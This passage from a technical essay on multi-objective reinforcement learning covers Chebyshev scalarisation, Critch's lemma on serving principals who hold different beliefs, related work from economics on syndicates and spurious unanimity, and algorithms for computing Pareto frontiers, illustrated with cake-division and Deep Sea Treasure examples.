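A different formula can reach the points that weighted sums miss, even if the agent may not randomise. *Chebyshev scalarisation* starts from a reference pair (z1,z2) that is better for both principals than anything achievable. For a policy with the pair (x,y), it takes the larger of the two weighted shortfalls,

max(w1·(z1 − x), w2·(z2 − y)),

and the agent chooses the policy for which this number is smallest. With the reference pair (11,11) and equal weights, the options (10,0), (4,4) and (0,10) score 5.5, 3.5 and 5.5, so the agent chooses (4,4).

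Every efficient pair (u1,u2) has weights that select it, whatever the shape of the achievable set. If w1 is proportional to 1/(z1 − u1) and w2 to 1/(z2 − u2), the two weighted shortfalls are equal at (u1,u2). Any other pair is worse for at least one principal, since otherwise it would dominate (u1,u2). That principal's weighted shortfall is then larger, so the maximum is larger too.

With other weights, an efficient pair may tie with one that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. The version Roijers and colleagues give therefore adds a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls, which breaks such ties in favour of the efficient pair.

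However, like Nash's product, the score does not split into one part for each step, so the Bellman equation does not apply directly. With equal weights and z1 = z2, minimising the larger shortfall is the same as maximising the lower total. In the last example, an agent that looks only at the rewards still to come therefore prefers (4,4) to (0,5) every time, and achieves 5.5 instead of 6. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) makes the same point about agents that apply a nonlinear function to the values of the current state.

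There are two ways around the difficulty, one for each criterion.

- For a function of the expected totals, Roijers and colleagues cite a linear programme by Patrice Perny and Paul Weng (2010). The expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure, so one can minimise a number t subject to the flow constraints and the condition that neither weighted shortfall exceeds t. The solution may randomise.
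- For the expectation of a function, one can add the rewards collected so far to the state and pay a single reward at the end. The Bellman equation then holds again, but the number of states can grow enormously. Deep Sea Treasure has 60 cells that the submarine can visit and a limit of 1,000 steps, so adding the time spent turns 60 states into as many as 60,000.

Van Moffaert and colleagues' algorithm computes each action's Chebyshev score from the estimated future rewards in the current state and picks the action with the best score. On Deep Sea Treasure, it reached an average hypervolume of 938.29, compared with 762 for weighted sums. This closes less than half the gap to 1,155.

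In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the comparison with newer standard software and added Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated value pairs for every state and action instead of a single score. They discounted rewards by 0.9 per step, trained the two scalarised methods with 11 different weightings, and averaged over 10 runs.

| Method | Pairs found | Hypervolume |
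|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Reference frontier | 10 | 801.84 |

The result for weighted sums is what the geometry predicts. With discounting, the nearest and farthest treasures are still the only two corners, so more weightings would not have helped. Pareto Q-learning did better than its count suggests, because the tenth pair, which it missed, is not efficient at this discount factor. That pair is (6.78, −7.46), the discounted result for the treasure worth 24, and the treasure worth 16 dominates it with about (6.89, −6.13). The nearly identical hypervolumes in the last two rows fit this explanation.

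The Chebyshev method's three pairs are harder to defend. If we follow the method's settings and put the reference point 4 units above the best discounted totals, equal weights should select the treasure worth 50. But Shah and Jeewa do not list it among the pairs the method settled on. They suspect a bias towards certain regions of the frontier, and report that both scalarised methods found some pairs during training and then lost them. Choosing actions by future rewards alone is a likely cause.

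Other algorithms have done better on the version with the concave frontier. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) recovered all ten treasures with a single network, while one of the two methods the paper compared it with found only the nearest and the farthest. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) combined Chebyshev scores with a network that takes the rewards collected so far as input, which is another way of enlarging the state.

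Weighted sums sometimes do better than Chebyshev scores in practice. Shah and Jeewa also tested a larger problem, Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of objects and the true frontier is unknown. With 64 weightings, weighted sums reached a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for the Chebyshev method. Weighted sums also found more undominated results (12 against 9 in the paper's summary table, 14 against 11 in its text). Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states and actions. A method that can reach every efficient point in theory may still find fewer of them than weighted sums do if its learning rule is unreliable or the frontier has few dents.

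## The 2017 lemma, and principals who hold different beliefs

Alice and Bob may disagree about the facts as well as about who should get the cake. Maximising a weighted sum of their expected utilities still gives the Pareto-optimal policies, provided that each principal's expected utility uses that principal's own beliefs. An agent that maximises such a sum gives more weight over time to the principal whose predictions come true.

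Critch derived this result in January 2017. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, notes that AI developers have very different beliefs about how hard it is to align AI systems with human goals. It suggests that a formal way of resolving such disagreements could make cooperation more attractive than a race. Critch and Russell presented a revised version in October 2017, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added a small experiment.

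### One policy, two models of the world

Each principal describes the agent's task with a POMDP. The two POMDPs have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so any policy for one is also a policy for the other. The states, the transition probabilities, the chance of each observation in each state and the utility functions may all differ. If the states are s1, s2, …, the observations o1, o2, … and the actions a1, a2, …, principal j gives this course of events the probability

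Pj(s1) · product over all steps i of [Pj(oi | si) · π(ai | hi) · Pj(si+1 | si,ai)],

where hi is the agent's history at step i, and π(ai | hi) is the probability that the policy chooses ai after that history. The principals agree on the policy's part of this product and may disagree about everything else.

All three papers assume that the principals know the policy. The two 2017 papers also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and so on, and still disagree. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two people with the same prior could not be in this position, so Alice and Bob must have different priors. This assumption excludes cases where Alice would change her mind if she knew what Bob has seen. Critch leaves those cases open, but suggests that Alice might accept a lower weight in exchange for Bob's information.

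### The lemma and its proof

According to the lemma, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are nonnegative weights w1 and w2, adding up to 1, for which it maximises

w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2].

Here E1[U1] is principal 1's expected utility by principal 1's beliefs, and E2[U2] is principal 2's by principal 2's beliefs.

The proof is the separating-line argument. Once-for-all mixtures make the achievable set convex, so a supporting line through an efficient pair provides the weights.

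The argument doesn't require Alice and Bob to share beliefs. A mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of the expected utilities of the policies in it. This holds for Alice under her probabilities and for Bob under his, as long as both assign the same chances to the agent's random draw between policies. Each policy is then a point in the plane, with Alice's and Bob's expected utilities as its coordinates, and the rest of the argument doesn't refer to their beliefs.

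We can also represent a disagreement about facts as a difference in taste. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red. Her expected utility for every policy, and therefore the geometry, would be the same if she thought red and green equally likely but valued a red cake 1.8 times as much as before and a green one 0.2 times as much, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The achievable set is a polytope because there are finitely many actions, observations and steps. The two 2017 papers infer that it is a polytope from the mixing assumption, but mixing only makes it convex.

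The lemma is correct under the weak definition of Pareto optimality, which Critch uses, as do Desai and colleagues. Critch and Russell use the strong definition but still allow zero weights, so the "if" half of their lemma can fail. For example, if one action gives the two principals utilities of (1,0) and another gives them (1,1), both actions maximise the weighted sum with weights of (1,0). The agent may then choose the first action, even though the second dominates it. Because the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities is a polytope, requiring both weights to be positive corrects their lemma and the "if" half of the theorem that they build on it.

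### How the weights shift

The principals choose the weights before the agent starts, but the agent acts one step at a time. To work out what the weighted sum implies after some observations, the papers combine the two POMDPs into one. In the combined POMDP, a coin that the agent never sees lands on 1 with probability w1 and on 2 with probability w2. If it lands on 1, the world follows principal 1's POMDP and the agent's utility is U1. If it lands on 2, the world follows principal 2's POMDP and the agent's utility is U2.

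In this *mixture POMDP*, the agent's expected utility is w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2]. The policies that the lemma describes are therefore the optimal policies of a single POMDP. (Both 2017 papers contain misprints here. They use principal 2's expectation in both terms, and they multiply each observation's probability by the coin's probability a second time.)

Now take a history h. Let Lj(h) be the probability that principal j gives to the observations in h if the agent takes the actions in h, and let π(h) be the product of the policy's probabilities for those actions. The courses of events that pass through h contribute

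π(h) · (w1·L1(h)·E1[U1 | h] + w2·L2(h)·E2[U2 | h])

to the weighted sum. From h onwards, the agent's choices affect only the two conditional expectations. The factor π(h) is common to both terms, so if it is positive, the agent must maximise the expression in brackets. Principal j's weight is now wj·Lj(h). Each new observation multiplies a principal's weight by the probability that this principal gave it in advance. If we scale the new weights to add up to 1, they are the probabilities of the two sides of the coin by Bayes' rule. The agent can find its whole policy by working backwards from the last step.

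If the principals have the same beliefs, L1(h) and L2(h) are always equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes. The papers call this special case Harsanyi's formula, though strictly speaking it is the frontier result, not Harsanyi's theorem.

Critch also considers an agent that takes the coin literally. It would believe that one principal is right both about the world and about what to value, and would try to find out which. He calls the coin a fiction that links "is" and "ought", but thinks a person who behaved this way might feel that observing the world was answering a moral question.

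According to the main theorem in all three papers, every Pareto-optimal policy satisfies the recursion at every history. This is too strong, because π(h) is zero at histories that the policy's own actions never reach. Suppose a robot can cut the cake now or wait, and if it waits, it can then cut the cake or throw it away. A policy that cuts the cake now, but would throw it away after waiting, achieves (20,20) and is Pareto-optimal, yet it violates the recursion at the history where the robot has waited, which never occurs. Critch and Russell note that the agent may do anything after observations with probability zero, but here the robot's own choice rules out the history. The recursion is necessary only at histories that can occur under the policy. One can always change the agent's plans for the other histories to satisfy the recursion there too, without affecting either principal's expected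 utility.

### A bet on the colour of the cake

In the full version of Critch and Russell's story, Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, but neither cares about the colour. The robot sees the cake before it decides, so a deterministic policy consists of one option for each colour. There are nine such policies, and five of them are at the corners of the frontier.

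| If red | If green | Alice | Bob | Best if Alice's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | 18/19 or more |
| Whole cake to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 | Between 9/11 and 18/19 |
| Whole cake to Alice | Whole cake to Bob | 27 | 27 | Between 2/11 and 9/11 |
| Half each | Whole cake to Bob | 18 | 29 | Between 1/19 and 2/11 |
| Whole cake to Bob | Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | 1/19 or less |

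Cutting the cake whatever its colour still gives expected utilities of (20,20), but this is no longer Pareto-optimal. The policy in the middle row, which Critch and Russell describe as a bet, gives each principal an expected utility of 27 according to their own beliefs.

The recursion gives the same thresholds. The robot gives Alice the whole cake if the current ratio of her weight to Bob's is above 2, gives Bob the whole cake if the ratio is below 1/2, and splits it if the ratio is in between. Seeing a red cake multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and seeing a green one divides it by 9. The robot therefore gives Alice all of a red cake if the original ratio was above 2/9, which means her weight was above 2/11. It gives her all of a green cake only if the original ratio was above 18, which means her weight was above 18/19.

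A robot that keeps its weights fixed and applies them to the two expected utilities after seeing the cake cannot give both principals more than 20. The colour is no evidence of how much anyone enjoys cake, so if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot cuts the cake whatever its colour, and both principals get 20. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake. At exactly 2/3, these two options tie, and the robot can use the colour to choose between them. It may reach (29,18) this way, but Bob never gets more than half the cake, so his expected utility cannot exceed 20. The same limit applies to Alice at 1/3.

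### A frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the recursion on a modified version of FrozenLake, a simulated grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not intend. The agent sees its position and computes its policy in advance with an approximate method for solving POMDPs.

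When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied principal 2's weight by 0.8 and left principal 1's unchanged. After eight successes, the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's had grown almost sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given this event probability zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the lost weight, so a principal who enters such an agreement certain of something risks permanently losing all influence over the agent.

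Desai and colleagues also measured how the losing principal would judge the agent at each step, by running 100 simulations from that point in a world that followed the losing principal's beliefs. On the firm ice, principal 2 expected a good result until the agent turned, and then the estimate fell sharply. On the slippery ice, principal 1 could tell after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1, which would give a principal reason to stop cooperating.

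Two of the three referees who reviewed *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for NIPS found the experiments thin, because the paper is about POMDPs but its example has few states and the agent sees all of them. One objected to the term "reinforcement learning", because the agent computes its policy from known models instead of learning from rewards. Another admired the idea but doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours the other side. This referee also thought that principals might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough.

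The cake example shows that a principal can gain by misreporting her beliefs, although one referee suggested that the method discourages cheating because a principal gains from supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose the weights are equal and the robot has to rely on what Alice says she believes. If she reports her real belief, she expects 27. If she claims to think red and green equally likely, a red cake still goes entirely to her, but a green one now lowers the ratio of her weight to Bob's only to 5/9, which is above 1/2, so the robot cuts it. By her real beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Pretending to be less sure protects her against being wrong, because she gets a share of a green cake that would otherwise all go to Bob. Critch lists honest reporting of beliefs among the problems still to solve.

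### Syndicates and survivors

Economists had studied groups with different beliefs half a century earlier. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) defines a *syndicate* as a group of people who make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. Its members may differ in their risk tolerance and in the probabilities they assign to events. Wilson asks when an efficient syndicate behaves like one person with a single utility function and a single set of beliefs. He had already solved a special case with a sequence of payments in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967).

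Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, work through an example that shows the same shift in weights as the cake. Two people share a payoff x that depends on a number s between 0 and 1. The utility of each is the logarithm of their share. The first thinks all values of s equally likely, with density 1. The second expects higher values, with density 2s. Under an efficient contract with equal weights, a small transfer between them must not change the weighted sum for any value of s. If z1 and z2 are their shares, this means

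1/z1 = 2s/z2,

so z1 = x/(1 + 2s) and z2 = 2sx/(1 + 2s). Each share is proportional to the density that its owner gave to the value of s that occurred. If s is 1/4, the second person's density is 1/2, and the first person gets two thirds of the payoff. The group as a whole acts like one person with density 1/2 + s, the average of the two. The mixture POMDP with equal weights makes the same prediction.

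If the second person's utility is instead the square root of the share, no single person would behave as the group does. Wilson had concluded that a group with different beliefs acts like one person exactly when everybody's share in each state is a linear function of the payoff. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected this by showing that linear sharing is sufficient, but necessary only if every way of splitting the group into smaller groups also produces syndicates.

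The mixture POMDP needs no such condition because its requirements are weaker. Wilson requires the group's utility to depend on its total payoff, separately from its beliefs. In the mixture POMDP, the agent's utility also depends on the hidden coin, which determines which principal's beliefs are true.

Over a long period, small differences in accuracy can determine who gets all the cake. Suppose the robot distributes a new cake every day, and Alice and Bob keep their original beliefs about each new cake regardless of the colours they have seen. If 18 of the first 30 cakes are red, neither has predicted the colours well, but the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's has grown by a factor of 9^(18 − 12) = 531,441. If the weights were equal at the start, Alice now gets the whole cake every day, and it would take a long run of green cakes to change that. Both expected to come out ahead when they agreed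 to the policy. If they had learned from the colours instead, their predictions would have moved closer together and the ratio would have changed far less.

*If You're So Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies this process in markets and shows that, in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only discount factors and beliefs determine whether a consumer survives or vanishes in the long run. All else equal, complete markets favour people who learn by Bayes' rule and whose prior does not exclude the truth. These conclusions may fail in markets where people cannot trade claims on every event. The robot in the cake example behaves like a complete market, and a principal who worries about vanishing should consider this before agreeing to its policy.

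### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the colour to cutting the cake, but they cannot both be right about the colour. Suppose everybody knows that red has probability p. The bet then yields (30p, 30(1 − p)). This pair lies on the edge of the original triangle where the robot never cuts the cake, so unless p is 0 or 1, some policy that ignores the colour is better for both. At p = 1/2, for example, the bet yields (15,15), while cutting the cake yields (20,20). Any bystander who is uncertain about the colour will therefore think that both principals could do better.

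The economist Philippe Mongin called agreement of this kind *spurious unanimity*. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate it with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. If both are 90% sure, the duel gives each an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 by his own beliefs, so it dominates not fighting. An agent that followed the lemma would have to arrange the duel, whatever the weights.

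Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler think that society need not endorse a choice that people agree on only because their beliefs conflict. They require society to be indifferent between two alternatives only when everybody is indifferent between them and everybody assigns the same probabilities to their outcomes. They prove that under this condition society's utility function is a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions, and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. With equal coefficients, society gives each gentleman an even chance of winning, so each one's expected utility from the duel is −2, and society prefers that they do not fight. It also prefers cutting the cake to the bet. Earlier work had shown that the unrestricted condition is incompatible with a society that has one utility function and one set of probabilities, unless one person is a dictator.

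*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people can also agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. Suppose a ball is in one of three boxes. Alice has learned that it is in box 1 or 2, Bob has learned that it is in box 2 or 3, and each considers the two remaining boxes equally likely. Both give probability 1/2 to "box 1 or 3", so the restricted condition applies to a bet on that event. But if they pooled what they know, they would realise that the ball is in box 2 and the bet must lose.

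A milder proposal changes the definition of dominance instead. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) defines it so that one alternative dominates another only if everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs and there is some single belief under which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief. In the colour example, Alice prefers the bet only if 30p > 20, so p > 2/3, and Bob prefers it only if p < 1/3. No single belief satisfies both conditions, so the bet no longer dominates cutting the cake.

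This rule still allows people to share risks. In one of their examples, Agnes is 90% sure that her company will succeed, but she will not risk $1 million of her own money. Barry thinks the chance of success is only 30%, but he will invest the $1 million in return for half of the $10 million profit. His expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. The deal would also suit both of them if they shared either one's belief.

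The new definition gives the robot more acceptable policies. No policy dominates cutting the cake any more, and none dominates the bet either. But cutting the cake never maximises the lemma's weighted sum, because whatever the weights, some policy on the frontier scores higher.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) instead discusses the principle that society must respect unanimous choices if people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes, even if their beliefs differ. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (2015), Blume, Cogley and colleagues propose a criterion for ranking financial markets when traders disagree, and it can favour restrictions on trade.

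A defender of the lemma can answer that the agent works for Alice and Bob. If it refuses the bet, it gives each of them a policy they consider worse, because of a belief neither of them holds. The refusal may also achieve nothing. If the robot always cut the cake, Alice and Bob could agree beforehand that whoever was wrong about the colour would hand over their half, and each would again expect 27. Even Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

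This answer seems convincing when the principals understand the bet, bear all its consequences and will accept the result. It is less convincing when two governments bet with the interests of citizens who were never asked. Their agreement shows that each government expects to win, which is poor evidence that the policy is good for the citizens. Critch and Russell expect such contracts to make negotiations more successful only if the principals remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled.

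### Different discount rates

The relative weights also drift if the principals agree about the facts but discount the future at different rates, as in the stay-or-go problem. Each step multiplies the ratio w1/w2 by γ1/γ2, the ratio of their discount factors. Unlike the shift caused by different beliefs, this drift does not depend on what the agent observes, so the principals can calculate it in advance.

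The two effects multiply. When 60% of the cakes are red, Alice's better predictions multiply the ratio of her weight to Bob's by about 1.55 per day on average. If Alice discounts by 0.6 per day and Bob by 0.99, her impatience multiplies the ratio by about 0.61 per day. The product is about 0.94, so the ratio shrinks over time and Bob eventually gets all the cake, even though Alice predicts better.

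An agent that ignores the drift can put off an action forever. In the stay-or-go problem with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and twice as much weight on principal 1 as on principal 2, the best plan was to stay once and then go. An agent that applies the original weights at every step, as if no time had passed, always plans to stay once more and then go, so it never goes. The principals get (2,0) instead of (1,6.4).

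Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed in 2015 that the difficulty is general. If people discount at different rates, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities leads to inconsistent choices over time, unless one person dictates. Their result concerns a group that reapplies the same rule at each date. An agent avoids the inconsistency if it commits to one plan at the start and lets the ratio change as the plan requires.

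*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, the 2023 paper that called Harsanyi's weights context-free, reaches a similar conclusion for machines. When the principals' discount factors differ, the agent's combined reward cannot depend only on the current state and action. If the agent can see the state, and the principals' utilities are sums of discounted rewards, it needs to remember only one extra number, the current ratio of the weights.

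## Computing the whole frontier by varying the weights

Before Alice and Bob settle on a policy, they may want to see all the efficient ones. If the achievable set is a polygon, a list of the frontier's vertices is enough, because once-for-all mixtures of neighbouring vertices give every point on the edges between them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term *convex coverage set* for a set of policies that includes a best one for every choice of weights. A single-objective solver can find the best policy for any given weights. There are infinitely many weights to try, but with two principals a simple search finds a finite number that suffice.

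### Searching between two answers

Let a *solve* be one run of the solver with one pair of weights. The search works as follows.

1. Solve for each principal alone. This gives the two ends of the frontier.
2. Take two neighbouring pairs found so far, (a,b) and (c,d), where c is greater than a and b is greater than d. Make the weights proportional to w1 = b − d and w2 = c − a. They are perpendicular to the line joining the two pairs, which therefore tie.
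3. Solve with these weights. If the result scores higher than the two pairs, it is a new efficient pair between them, and step 2 applies again on each side of it. If not, the two pairs are the ends of an edge, and the search between them stops.

The search can safely stop when no achievable pair scores higher than the two ends. The line through them is then a supporting line and, because both weights are positive, every point on the segment between them is efficient.

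When Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake, the frontier has the vertices (30,0), (29,18), (27,27), (18,29) and (0,30). The search takes nine solves.

| Solve | Between | Alice's weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1 | (30,0) |
| 2 | | 0 | (0,30) |
| 3 | (30,0) and (0,30) | 1/2 | (27,27) |
| 4 | (30,0) and (27,27) | 9/10 | (29,18) |
| 5 | (30,0) and (29,18) | 18/19 | No improvement |
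| 6 | (29,18) and (27,27) | 9/11 | No improvement |
| 7 | (27,27) and (0,30) | 1/10 | (18,29) |
| 8 | (27,27) and (18,29) | 2/11 | No improvement |
| 9 | (18,29) and (0,30) | 1/19 | No improvement |

For a frontier with five vertices, five solves each find a vertex and four each confirm an edge. In general, a frontier with V vertices has V − 1 edges, so the search takes 2V − 1 solves. In *How good is the Chord algorithm?*, Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2013) credit this count to Eisner and Severance. The count assumes that the solver always returns a vertex. If two vertices tie, the solver may return a point on the edge between them, and each such point adds two solves.

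The first two solves each give one principal zero weight, so the solver has to break ties correctly. In the biscuit problem, solving for Alice alone can return (30,0) instead of (30,5). The search would later find (30,5) too and report the vertical edge between them as part of the frontier, although only its upper end is efficient. Przybylski, Klamroth and Lacour (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Dichotomic Search Algorithm*, therefore start from efficient pairs. One way to get them is to solve a second time, for Bob, among the policies that are optimal for Alice. In a discounted MDP, the solver can do this by keeping only the actions that are optimal for Alice in each state and then solving for Bob with those actions.

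A sufficiently small positive weight for Bob also breaks the tie. In the colour problem, a weight of 0.1 is too large and would return (29,18), missing the end of the frontier. Daskalakis and colleagues write that any nonnegative weights lead to a Pareto-optimal solution, which is true only if the solver breaks ties in favour of a principal whose weight is zero.

Jared Cohon described the search in 1978. In *Bicriteria Transportation Problem* (1979), Aneja and Nair developed it for shipping goods when two totals matter, such as cost and energy use. They searched among the pairs of totals instead of the shipping plans because there are usually far fewer extreme pairs than extreme plans. *Approaches for Biobjective Integer Linear Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the method as part of the field's folklore. Long before, Archimedes approximated a parabola in this way to find an area. People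 in computer graphics also use the idea to simplify curves.

On a smooth frontier the search never finishes, but its approximation improves quickly. For the cake that the robot can cut anywhere, the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 30. The largest gap between the arc and the chords joining the known points is 8.8 after two solves, 2.3 after three, 0.58 after five and 0.14 after nine. Doubling the number of chords cuts the gap to about a quarter. Daskalakis and colleagues also study the ratio of the number of solves the search uses to the smallest number that could achieve the same accuracy. In the worst case, no algorithm can keep this ratio below a fixed constant, but it is far smaller on the random problems they analyse.

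### An even grid of weights

Evenly spaced weights can miss some vertices and return the same one repeatedly. If Alice's weight takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, seven of the eleven solves return (27,27), and the other four each return a different one of the remaining vertices. This grid finds all five vertices, but partly by luck. With steps of 0.2, four of the six solves return (27,27), and the grid misses (29,18) and (18,29).

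The eleven answers also do not show that the list is complete. A weight of 0.8 selects (27,27) and a weight of 0.9 selects (29,18), but another vertex could lie between them, just below (28.8,19.8). The bisection search rules this out by solving at a weight of 9/11.

In 1997, Indraneel Das and John Dennis explained why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced points on a frontier. The weights fix the slope of the supporting line, so the points are evenly spaced only if the slope changes at a suitable rate along the frontier. On the quarter circle, the eleven weights give tolerable spacing, with points between 6 and 11 degrees apart. On the frontier of the colour problem, the weights that select (29,18) and (18,29) lie close to 1 and 0, so most of the solves on an even grid use weights in the middle of the range.

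The sensor that Luo and Pappas studied has the same problem. Trying weights of 110, 120 and so on up to 170 on each transmission would give the same policy seven times.

### Many weights at once, or the most promising first

In 2008, Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan proposed *convex hull value iteration*, which finds the best policies for all weights at once. It stores a set of value pairs for each state, instead of the single value used in ordinary dynamic programming. To update a state, it adds each action's rewards to the discounted pairs of the possible next states, averaged by their probabilities. It then combines the results for all actions and keeps only the pairs that are best for some weights.

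In the stay-or-go problem with a discount factor of 0.5 for both principals, the third pass produces the pairs (1.75,0) and (1,0.5) for staying in state 1, and (0,1.5) for going. The method removes (1,0.5) because it lies below the line between the other two. White's method from 1982 would keep it because neither of the others dominates it. The remaining pairs approach (2,0) and (0,2), the two ends of the true frontier. Roijers and colleagues list versions of the method that learn from experience instead of using a known model.

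Roijers and co-authors later developed *optimistic linear support*, which also solves for one choice of weights at a time. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) explains the method using a function that gives, for each choice of weights, the highest weighted sum among the pairs found so far. After the first three solves in the colour problem, this function is the largest of 30w, 27 and 30(1 − w), where w is Alice's weight. Its slope changes at w = 0.1 and w = 0.9, where two known pairs tie. These are the *corner weights*, and with two principals the bisection search would use the same ones.

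What is new is the order in which the method solves the corner weights, with the largest possible gain first. The true maximum is a convex function of w, so between two solved weights it cannot rise above the straight line joining their values. It is 27 at w = 0.5 and 30 at w = 1, so it is at most 29.4 at w = 0.9. The best known pair scores 27 there, so the possible gain is 2.4. Solving at w = 0.9 finds (29,18), which scores 27.9. The new corner weights, 9/11 and 18/19, have possible gains of only about 0.7 and 0.5, so the method next solves at w = 0.1, where the possible gain is still 2.4. If the principals stop early, they know the most by which any weighted sum could still improve.

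This guarantee requires an exact solver. Mossalam and colleagues use neural networks that learn by trial and error, and note that nobody can then bound the error. Roijers and colleagues report that starting from what an agent learned for similar weights greatly reduces the experience it needs. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) still uses the neural-network version, because that version can use existing algorithms for the single-objective grid problem.

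### One solve and a walk along the edges

Li and colleagues (ICLR 2025) need to solve for an optimal policy only once. They prove that for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the deterministic policies at two neighbouring vertices differ in the action for a single state. As the weights change, the best policy switches when two actions in some state become equally good, and this happens in two states at exactly the same weights only by coincidence.

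Their proof uses agents that choose at random in every state between the actions of the two neighbouring policies. All these agents maximise the weighted sum at the edge's weights, so their results must lie on the edge. Changing the probabilities moves the result along a straight line if the two policies differ in one state, but if they differ in more, the results almost always trace a curve, which cannot lie on a straight edge.

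The algorithm of Li and colleagues uses this fact to walk along the frontier.

1. Solve once with positive weights. The resulting deterministic policy is efficient.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state's action. With S states and A actions there are S·(A − 1) of them.
3. Discard the policies that others in this group dominate, and compute the convex hull of the remaining results together with the current one. The efficient edges and faces of this small hull that meet at the current result also belong to the true frontier.
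4. Move to the new vertices on those edges and faces and repeat, until every vertex on the list has had its turn.

In the colour problem, the two colours are the states. The algorithm assumes shared beliefs, but we can rewrite Alice's and Bob's disagreement as a difference in taste, as before. Solving with a weight of 0.96 for Alice gives (30,0), where she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Changing the plan for one colour gives (29,18), (27,27), (21,2) or (3,3). (27,27) dominates the last two. Alice loses 1/18 of a unit for each unit Bob gains in moving to (29,18), and 1/9 in moving to (27,27), so the edge leads to (29,18). The walk continues through (27,27) and (18,29) to (0,30), and each step changes the robot's plan for one colour.

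In such a small problem the walk evaluates all nine deterministic policies, so it saves no computation. But with 50 states and 20 actions there are 20^50 deterministic policies, and each has only 950 neighbours.

The method requires a fully known, finite, discounted MDP that can start in any state, so that a change of action in any state can affect the result. Li and colleagues state in a supporting lemma that in any set the Pareto-optimal points are exactly those that maximise a sum with positive weights. This is false at the ends of the quarter disc, but they need the lemma only for polytopes, where it is true.

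The word "almost" matters in practice, because people often design problems with symmetries. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that red and green are equally likely. The neighbouring vertices (30,0) and (20,20) then differ in the plan for both colours, and changing the plan for one colour gives (25,10), halfway along the edge. With two principals, the walk can stop at this point and then continue. If we turn the weights slightly past those of the edge, the current policy is no longer the best, and any such policy can be improved by changing the action in a single state. If the turn is small enough, this change gives another point on the same edge.

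Li and colleagues also compare the number of operations each method needs. A solve takes on the order of S⁴A + S³A² operations, and evaluating one policy for D rewards takes S³D. Optimistic linear support needs a solve for every vertex and compares each new result with all the earlier ones. The walk needs a single solve, but it evaluates about S·A neighbours at every vertex, which takes about S⁴AD operations. For a fixed number of rewards, this is of the same order as a solve unless there are more actions than states, so the formulas do not show that replacing the solves saves much computation. The advantage may come mainly from the simpler geometry. A careful program could evaluate the neighbours faster, since changing one action alters only one row of the transition matrix.

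The experiments show that the walk has an advantage on small problems. With three rewards, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, it found the same complete frontier as a program that checked every deterministic policy, of which there are 5,764,801 with 8 states and 7 actions. With four rewards and 5 or 8 states, the running time of optimistic linear support rose steeply as the problems grew, while the walk's rose much more slowly. The walk was also faster on every grid that Li and colleagues tried in a version of Deep Sea Treasure with random rewards.

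An exact frontier can still be too large to compute. In tests with three rewards and between 10 and 50 states, the number of vertices grew roughly in proportion to S³A. Doubling the number of states then gives eight times as many vertices and, by the complexity formula, about 128 times as much computation.

### Long-run averages

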